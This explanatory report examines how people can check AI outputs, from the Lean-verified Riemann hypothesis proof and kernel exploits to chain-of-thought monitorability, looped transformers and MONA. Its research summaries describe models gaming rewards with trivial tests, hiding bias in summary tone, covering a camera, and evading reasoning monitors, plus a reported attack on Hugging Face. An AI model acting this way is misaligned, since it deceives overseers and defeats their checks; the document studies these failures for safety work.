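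Alpöge did not have to formulate the hypothesis himself, which removed the main opportunity for a faulty statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal version in Mathlib. In essence it is:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input. A mathematician who knows a little Lean can check this statement in minutes, though she must trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

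### What the checkers did

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying that the formal statement and the proof were correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprinted it in full. The joint statement follows Buzzard's four questions. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Volunteers had written a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several kernels had accepted the exported proof. The export can't run as a program, so malicious code hidden in the source could not have interfered with their checks.

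A log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), records that all 175,187 modules compile without errors and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because Lean accepts them without proof, so a dishonest author could add the desired conclusion as one.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list of axioms matters. The company's researchers used Lean to take a tiny slice of a text, starting far past the text's end. By Lean's logical definition the slice was empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Anything can be proved from a contradiction like this, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed the "proof" as valid. However, its list of axioms included a fourth entry, which assumes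 that the compiled code's answer is correct. The list for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no such entry.

Flaws in the kernel are more serious because the list of axioms doesn't reveal them. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even when the user ran the standard tool for comparing statements. Nanoda, an independent kernel, did not have this bug, but the person who found the Lean bug showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. Agreement between two kernels is therefore weaker evidence if the author of a proof is searching for bugs in both.

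Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded with con-leche, a kernel that has its own formal proof of correctness. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that some people had begun to wonder whether AI agents would exploit a kernel bug instead of proving a theorem. He had not seen an agent do so unless asked. The joint statement describes con-leche and con-ron, a version in another programming language, as proven unable to accept a false proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), is more cautious in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause errors, though de Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to affect con-ron as well.

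Claude also helped with the checking. It wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But Breitner had recommended nanoda and another checker, lean4lean, before con-leche existed, and both accepted the proof, as did third-party checkers in several programming languages. A mistake common to all of them seems very unlikely. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the official kernel had not finished checking the exported file on Sutherland's own machine on 22 November, though it had already accepted every module separately.

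### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The code itself was hard to study. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, only one of the files contained comments. Volunteers found that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds up the mathematics it requires. Deleting unused parts could shorten the proof by at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

Within days, Luke Sernau, an Anthropic researcher, released two much shorter versions that he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact one has about 76,000 lines of code. The other, meant for readers, has about 300,000, plus extensive notes and a guide. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for simplifications across the boundaries between files, and packed the result up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Several independent kernels accepted the new proof too.

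The shorter version is easier to recheck. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer. Access to hardware can limit who is able to judge an output. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the code. He compiled it only after Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine, so he depended on the company whose work he was checking.

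Mathematicians have not yet followed the argument in Sernau's version. When he released it, no mathematician had read it through, and it had no accompanying paper. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a draft explaining the methods in the original proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The two-year wait makes sense for a written proof because a reader might find a mistake later. It does little to make a proof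 that several kernels have accepted more certain, although it would give mathematicians time to understand it.

### Results with only part of a formal proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, which had spent an average of three hours on each result. Buzzard estimated on Xena that about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

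Having Lean code doesn't mean that a kernel has checked a paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining code would fail his tests, but in November nobody had systematically run all of those tests.

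A company applying the checkability requirement would have to sort these papers one by one. It could accept a main theorem if its formal statement and proof pass the tests, or only a corollary if just the corollary passes. A person would have to read everything else, which is a lot of work across 722 papers. Reviewers who see that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the whole paper has been checked when the check covers only one part.

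Mathematicians sometimes read an AI's argument and rewrite it so that specialists can follow it without relying on a program's verdict. They reportedly did this for a May 2026 AI result on the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Riemann hypothesis proof had no such rewritten version when it appeared.

A proof that people can read may still be unverified, though. The day after Alpöge's announcement, Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* described a competing proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford who had worked on it for twelve years without AI. Mathematicians could try to follow Masullo's argument, but it had no Lean version, so it was too early to know whether it held. They had excellent reason to think Alpöge's proof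 was right, even though they couldn't follow it.

### Is it enough to trust the check?

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before AI could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions have different colors. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer to check them, which nobody could have done by hand.

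The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and confirm it herself. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-color proof. Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem as proved changed the concept of proof, because belief in the theorem now rested partly on evidence about how well a machine works, as in an experimental science. He did not claim that the theorem was false or that mathematicians should reject it.

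Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people find out that something is a proof and isn't part of what makes it one. On this view, a computer extends the means of checking, as pencil and paper do. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that ordinary proofs also rest on evidence of reliability, since a mathematician who does a long calculation by hand has to trust that she did it correctly. In 1998 Tyler Burge went further, arguing that a person can be entitled to rely on a computer's result without first investigating the computer, much as she may accept another person's word.

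In 2005 a formal proof of the four-color theorem largely settled doubts about errors in the program, but it was no more surveyable than the original proof. The Kepler conjecture is the best evidence for Detlefsen and Luker's view. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on the 1998 proof and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Human reading of a very long argument can therefore leave more doubt than checking by a kernel does, which is why Thomas Hales, who wrote that proof with Samuel Ferguson, began to formalize it.

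AI-written proofs have revived Tymoczko's worry. Montreal mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote about OpenAI's papers in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University takes a milder view in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. He thinks a proof that satisfies the computer will very probably satisfy him too, but that he won't understand it until he works through it.

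Friedman's description fits someone who reads in the news that Lean accepted the proof, but it fits less well for someone who reads the formal statement and runs several kernels on the file. The second reader relies on Lean's rules, Mathlib's definitions and her computer, and she can test each separately. Most people will depend on the dozens of people who ran the check, as they depend on referees for ordinary proofs, but the check takes less work to repeat than a referee's reading. Burge's comparison with human testimony seems too generous for AI-written text, since language models produce text that is intelligible but false. The kernel deserves more trust than the model because people have tested it, found bugs in it and fixed them.

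Whether the Riemann proof meets the checkability requirement therefore depends on what the checker must achieve. The proof passes if she needs only good grounds for accepting the theorem, and few long proofs have passed so clearly. If she must follow the argument, it fails, however many kernels accept it. It also has almost no legibility, since nobody reading the 17 million lines could expect to spot an error.

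The requirement that a checker can establish whether an output is "correct or good" could be read as accepting or rejecting a proof that no person can read. Lean establishes that the theorem is correct. Mathematicians also want a proof to explain why a result is true and to suggest methods for other problems, and Lean doesn't check for either. A company buying a sorting routine may want only correctness, but engineers who will have to modify the routine need to understand how it works, just as researchers need to understand a result they intend to build on.

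### Software, and outputs with no formal specification

The idea that an output should come with its own proof is older than language models. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys a safety rule, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, which is then easy to check.

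AI systems can now do some of the work of proving code correct. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, into the Lean language and then proved the code correct for every possible input, which testing can't do.

A proof of this kind covers only the properties in its specification. The obvious specification for a compressor is that decompressing the output returns the original data, but a program that leaves the data unchanged also satisfies it. The two-line theorem about sorting covers the order and the items but not speed, which the company also cares about. A reviewer has to notice what the specification is missing, which is easier than finding a bug in dense code but still takes skill.

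The theorem is also about the routine as Lean defines it, but the processor runs a compiled version. Trail of Bits exploited a mismatch between the two. A program with a valid proof can still misbehave if the compiler translates it incorrectly.

For advice, plans and policies, the difficulty comes before the proof, because nobody can write a specification that captures what makes them good. Suppose an AI system proposes a new bus network for a city. It could prove that the timetable needs no more than 200 buses and that no driver works more than eight hours without a break. But no kernel can check whether the network serves the city well, because that depends on how residents will respond and whose journeys matter most. The "fuzzy" research tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about are similar, since a formal proof can establish a theorem about a model of an AI system but not that the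 model resembles the real system.

Formal proof can still reduce how much of such outputs people have to judge. The city's planners would no longer need to check the drivers' hours and could spend the time on the forecasts. But they might also trust the forecasts more because the timetable came with a proof.

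## Limits on reasoning that people cannot read

A kernel accepts a valid proof no matter how the author found it, and the verifier in a prover-verifier game also checks only the finished text. Developers can also enforce legibility by restricting how a system reaches its solutions, so that people can follow the work behind an answer.

An answer is readable if the checker can follow it, and reasoning is readable if she can follow the steps that produced the answer. Either can be readable without the other. A model can work in private shorthand for thousands of words and then write a tidy solution, which is what a solver with a translator is designed to do. An AI system could also plan the sorting routine in plain English, explain which loops it will merge to save time, and still deliver code that the reviewer can't judge.

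Reading the reasoning helps most when the answer is hard to check on its own. For example, planners can't test an AI system's passenger forecast for a proposed bus network in advance, and they would want to know if the system had guessed the numbers.

### Why models reason in words

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why language models write down their reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of processing layers in order. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as written text, so a model that needs more steps in a row than its layers allow must write some of them down. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text because models learn to write from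 human writing.

A model may write out its reasoning because it cannot do the task otherwise (necessity) or because it tends to do so even when it could manage without (propensity). Necessity is more reliable for a monitor, a person or program that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious parts, because a model could stop writing out reasoning it doesn't need to. But even necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The rest may stay in the model's layers, and the model could in principle give words a private meaning.

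### Keeping the reasoning in ordinary language

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers weakens a model's tendency to write the way people do. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from readable English. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model for correctness alone, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. A developer can measure readability during training and go back to an earlier version of the model if readability falls.

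As an alternative, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate the reasoning into text that a monitor can read. This is harder than the task Kim and Lee gave their translator, because a translated chain of thought is useful only if it matches the model's actual reasoning. If the translator invented cleaner reasoning, it would remove the evidence that the monitor needs.

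### Leaving the reasoning text unrewarded

Developers who can read a model's reasoning may want to reward reasoning that looks good and penalize reasoning that looks bad. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, to catch it cheating on programming tasks. This worked far better than monitoring only the model's actions. But they warn that training a model against such a monitor can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. The proposed limit is therefore to reward the answer without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning.

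Training can also shape the reasoning text indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write pleasing answers may make its reasoning more pleasing too. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their scores. Korbak and colleagues also list penalties for length, which could lead a model to skip important steps. However, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training for shorter reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

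This limit restricts where a company can use a prover-verifier game. The game rewards a model for writing text that convinces a verifier, which suits a finished solution. If the company applied the game to the chain of thought, the model would write its reasoning to please a reader too. To avoid this, the company could reward the solution for being checkable and give the model a separate, unrewarded space to think.

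Korbak and colleagues allow exceptions to the limit. Rewarding good reasoning steps might make models reason more safely, and a developer could reasonably accept slightly less revealing text in return for a large improvement in behavior. They make no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning, because a company that did so might feel pressure to train the model to make the text look respectable.

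### Avoiding more work in unreadable steps

A developer can also change the architecture, the arrangement of layers, so that the model does more work before it writes each word. In a looped transformer, some layers process their own output several times. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers, sometimes called "neuralese", which nobody can yet read reliably. The effective depth is L_fixed + T × L_loop, where L_fixed is the number of layers that run once, L_loop is the number that repeat, and T is the number of times they run. A model with 90 fixed layers and 10 that run four times has 100 layers but an effective depth of 130.

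The extra depth lets the model take more steps in a row without writing anything down, so fewer tasks force it to put its reasoning into words. A looped model can still write a chain of thought. The proposed limit is to avoid such designs, or at least measure their effect before adopting them.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, measured that effect in Ouro, a family of small open models from ByteDance that let users change the number of loops. In tests designed to make monitoring harder, doubling the loops from four to eight cut the smaller model's monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the five other tasks stayed roughly stable. The models solved about as many problems as before, so worse performance doesn't explain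 the drop.

Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. That comparison is noisier, because the models also differed in training data and methods. Together the results suggest that looping can hide reasoning on some tasks, but they come from models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and may not hold for the largest systems.

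### Rewarding steps that an overseer endorses in advance

A different limit applies to the strategies a system learns rather than the text it writes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, an overseer judges how useful the system's action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. Training on each action uses only that step's reward, so later success cannot reinforce an earlier action.

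Write r(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in situation s, and γ for a discount on later rewards. The two training goals at step i are:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose the action that maximizes r(sᵢ, aᵢ) plus the expected sum of all later rewards, where a reward at step j counts γ^(j−i) as much.
- MONA: choose the action that maximizes r^I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r^A(sᵢ, aᵢ), where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval.

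The difference matters when an early action can make a later reward easier to earn. In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them, but none for thoroughness. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1.0, and the code then earns 1.0 on the easy tests but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favors easy tests because they lead to a total reward of 2.0 rather than 1.6. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 1.0 either way, so training doesn't favor the easy ones.

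With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but failed a better, hidden set. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs. This experiment and the next used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The setting is somewhat artificial because Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training would have something to improve.

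The second experiment shows how readable text can mislead. A model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than a model that ignored nationality could. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the forms, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

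The model's summaries conveyed nationality through tone. The summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an English teacher with the same figures warned of "very little disposable income". Both summaries were readable, but no sentence in either showed why the model decided as it did. The model apparently did not learn to do this from a penalty on the text, since it still conveyed nationality through tone in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it. They suspect that it already tended to avoid the subject before training.

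In the third experiment, a program moved blocks on a small grid. It earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the task when it saw a block fall in. A program that planned far ahead learned to cover the camera's view with one block and then push both blocks into the hole. With MONA, the program pushed in only one block, as intended. Random errors in the overseer's approval made the result worse, but the program could still do the task without cheating if it planned a little further ahead.

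Approval has to come from the overseer's judgement of the step. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The model then learned to cheat again by signalling nationality to the copy through the summary's tone.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognized the test questions and returned stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has one to influence the current reward, for example by making a plan sound better than it is. An overseer who believes fluent plans too easily is therefore as much of a problem as a checker who believes fluent explanations too easily. Developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer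 to judge accurately.

MONA also gives up strategies that nobody would have endorsed in advance. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably have marked it down. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the result of the game is a perfect measure of success. For tasks with unreliable measures, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or may only look successful, and people often can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes they consider limited enough to handle with better monitoring. MONA also doesn't guarantee a readable chain of thought, because it restricts what training reinforces, not how the model thinks within a step.

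### Measuring how readable reasoning is

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score reasoning from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the user who asked the question could read and follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps the user would need to reach the same answer. A complete argument in an unfamiliar language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a readable text that jumps to its conclusion can get the opposite scores. This definition of legibility is narrower than the one a checker looking for errors would need, because confused or mistaken reasoning still earns 4 if the user can follow it.

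A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the scores. To test it, the researchers damaged good texts on purpose. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting steps lowered coverage. They then scored five models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, using only correct answers:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
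|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are reassuring about the models of 2025, but they don't show that a weaker checker could use the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B scored almost perfectly here, yet its reasoning was among the least helpful to weaker models in the comparison by Roytburg and colleagues. A capable model may underestimate a reader's difficulties when it tries to predict them. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a way to detect decline early, not as a test against a model that tries to deceive.

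Other researchers measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can use the text to detect something about the model's behavior. A common test adds a hint to a question. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 20% of runs without the hint and in 80% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 80 points, or 75% of the hinted runs that gave that answer. If a monitor attributes the answer to the hint in 45% of these runs, its sensitivity is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. This is multiplied by the monitor's specificity, the share of other runs in which it correctly raises no alarm. If specificity is 90%, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a product of this kind, which gives 0 to a monitor that always raises an alarm. Wang and colleagues leave out false alarms, so the same monitor would score 100% on their measure.

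OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes 13 evaluations of three types. Intervention tests make a change, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that it affected the answer. Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a math problem that requires one of a few theorems, and check whether a monitor can tell which one the model used. Outcome tests check whether a monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as cheating on a programming task.

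Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI warned that much larger ones might. Monitorability was very low on one test of whether models told users what they wanted to hear.

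### Paying for readable reasoning with computing

Larger models do more computation for each word they write, so more of their reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold, and compared them at equal ability. It found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar results with much better monitorability. The smaller model uses more computation in total, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The term also covers the small loss of ability that may remain.

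For example, if the smaller model needs a fifth of the computing per word but writes eight times as many words, it uses 1.6 times as much computing, a tax of 60% in Leike's terms. It would also take longer to answer unless it wrote eight times as fast, and OpenAI did not count waiting time. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It measured ability only on mathematics, science and programming.

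A developer can also use the extra computing only on doubtful cases. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, made monitoring more accurate. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before its replies.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, a Fortune article, reports that in some studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. At those rates, a developer who refused the looped design would need 2 to 10 times as much computing for the same performance. These figures describe research models, and savings in a commercial system could be much smaller.

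### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's technical report, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and chains of thought that are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid monitoring in tests, the model sometimes succeeded, mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

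OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a review by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the UK's AI minister, the institute found that Astra could solve much harder problems without showing its reasoning, and that its raw reasoning was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. The institute had little time for the review and cautioned that its result on mathematics might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

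The facts about Astra's looped processing are less clear. Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra used looping, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. Six days after the release, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as a rumor in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Astra most likely uses some looping, but outsiders don't know how much.

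OpenAI is confident that changes to the architecture didn't cause the fall in monitorability. It links the fall to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. This fits its 2025 finding that larger models keep more of their thinking out of the text, and the results of Wang and colleagues don't contradict it. But looping would also increase that ability, so the correlation between the ability and the fall in monitorability fits both explanations. An independent test would need to compare versions of Astra with and without the loops.

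The reported gains in ability are large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also claims 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where Raschka reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores do not show how much looping contributed to the gains.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. If the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the difference could be due to less revealing reasoning rather than better behavior. Tests based only on a model's actions avoid this problem, and OpenAI reports improvements on some of those too.

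### Does the text show what drives the answer?

Korbak and colleagues call readable reasoning a valuable and fragile opportunity. The best evidence for its value comes from the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorization. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who led one of the inquiries, said that a lack of reasoning transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

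Critics reply that a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its answer. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which models left the real reason for a decision out of their reasoning, and the loan experiment is an especially clear case. Korbak and colleagues accept that the written reasoning is incomplete. They argue that reading it only has to catch some misbehavior that other methods miss, and that it is hardest for a model to bypass when a task is too difficult to do without writing.

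Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous behavior takes so much reasoning that a model has to write it out. Korbak and colleagues think sabotage and copying oneself to another computer probably do, but they consider the question open and expect the number of such tasks to shrink as models improve. Astra's results suggest that it is already shrinking. A harmless-looking chain of thought is also weak evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write it. Under the checkability requirement, a company could reject an output because its reasoning reveals cheating, but shouldn't accept one just because its reasoning looks clean.

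Views at OpenAI have become gloomier since the 2025 paper. Tomek Korbak, who now works there, said after Astra's release that he was "deeply worried" and that monitoring the chain of thought had "no good substitute now". Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but Gizmodo notes that the company has not defined the limit. Greenblatt wrote that the reported use of looping "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts worried more about the precedent for other developers than about Astra's own reasoning.

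Some researchers now want to agree on measurements before debating limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, called for an industry standard with technical specifications. OpenAI has published datasets and code from its own tests, along with results for several older models, so that other developers can report the same measures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a proposal from November, describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and gives developers an indicator to track for each. One condition is that reading the reasoning must catch more than watching the model's actions alone. Without that advantage, a company would have little reason to keep its models' reasoning readable, even if the text scored well for legibility.

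## Pressure from competitors

OpenAI's researchers say they limited looping in GPT-6 Astra to keep its reasoning legible, although looping makes a model cheaper to run. A competitor that limits it less could sell the same work at a lower price. More generally, systems built under the checkability requirement solve fewer problems or cost more to use, so some customers leave for a developer without the requirement, which then has more money to build its next system. If this argument is right, a careful developer acting alone has little effect on which outputs people end up using.

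### Performance, cost and date

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) breaks arguments about competitive pressure into parts. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it not much later than rivals finish theirs.

Requiring outputs that people can check lowers performance and raises costs. Performance falls because models trained to write legibly can be less accurate, a loss called the legibility tax, and because checkers have to reject correct outputs they can't verify. Costs rise because people spend time reading the outputs and the models need extra computing.

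The effect on release dates is harder to estimate. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike says OpenAI took about nine months to train GPT-3 on human feedback, and by 2022 could do the same for a new model in three because it could reuse its tools. Training for legibility might get faster in the same way. But Leike expected existing methods to fail once models do work that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then have to invent new methods while their competitors went ahead.

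How much each loss matters depends on what decides the contest. Kokotajlo sketches three scenarios, none of which he presents as the most likely:

- One AI system improves itself so fast that whoever builds it first gains control of the future. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but 100 days late, loses. Time spent on legibility is then very dangerous, while a modest loss of accuracy hardly matters.
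- AI agents take over the economy gradually, over several decades. The designs with the best mix of performance and cost spread, so a delay of some months is harmless but a permanent extra cost is not.
- Powerful factions maneuver against each other for almost a decade, and the one with the best AI advisers wins. Performance matters most, and the requirement would rule out good strategies that the advisers can't justify. A leader might also refuse to stake her country on a plan she can't judge, in which case an opaque adviser loses much of its advantage.

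Kokotajlo noticed that the argument threatens any plan in which aligned systems compete with unaligned ones, since at least one competitor will cut corners. He thought the gains from doing so might be small, in which case only very intense competition would make them decisive. He suggested hoping for a contest in which timing matters moderately, because nobody has time for alignment if it matters too much, and small differences in cost and performance have time to decide the outcome if it doesn't matter at all.

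### Two developers and a charge

Suppose two companies sell AI-written code, and each must decide whether to sell only code that a customer's programmers can check. Their profits, in arbitrary units, are:

| | B sells legible code | B sells opaque code |
|---|---|---|
| A sells legible code | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| A sells opaque code | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

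If B sells legible code, A earns 14 by selling opaque code and 10 by selling legible code. If B sells opaque code, A earns 6 by selling opaque code and 4 by selling legible code. A therefore earns more by selling opaque code whatever B does, and the same holds for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sell opaque code and earn 6 each, though each would earn 10 if both sold legible code.

Now suppose a government charges a company 5 for selling opaque code. A company that goes opaque alone earns 9, less than the 10 it would earn by staying legible. If both go opaque, each earns 1, and either could earn 4 by switching back. Each company therefore earns more by being legible, whatever the other does. Both stay legible and earn 10, and neither pays the charge.

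To keep both companies legible, the charge has to exceed 4, the gain from being the only opaque seller. With a charge of 3, a company that goes opaque alone earns 11, so switching is still profitable. The other company then does better by staying legible (earning 4) than by going opaque too (earning 3), so the market ends up with one seller of each kind.

The government must also detect violations. If it detects opaque code with probability d, a charge of 5 costs the company 5d on average, which exceeds 4 only if d is above 80%. If it detects a quarter of cases, the charge has to be more than 16. The government also has to decide who judges whether code is opaque.

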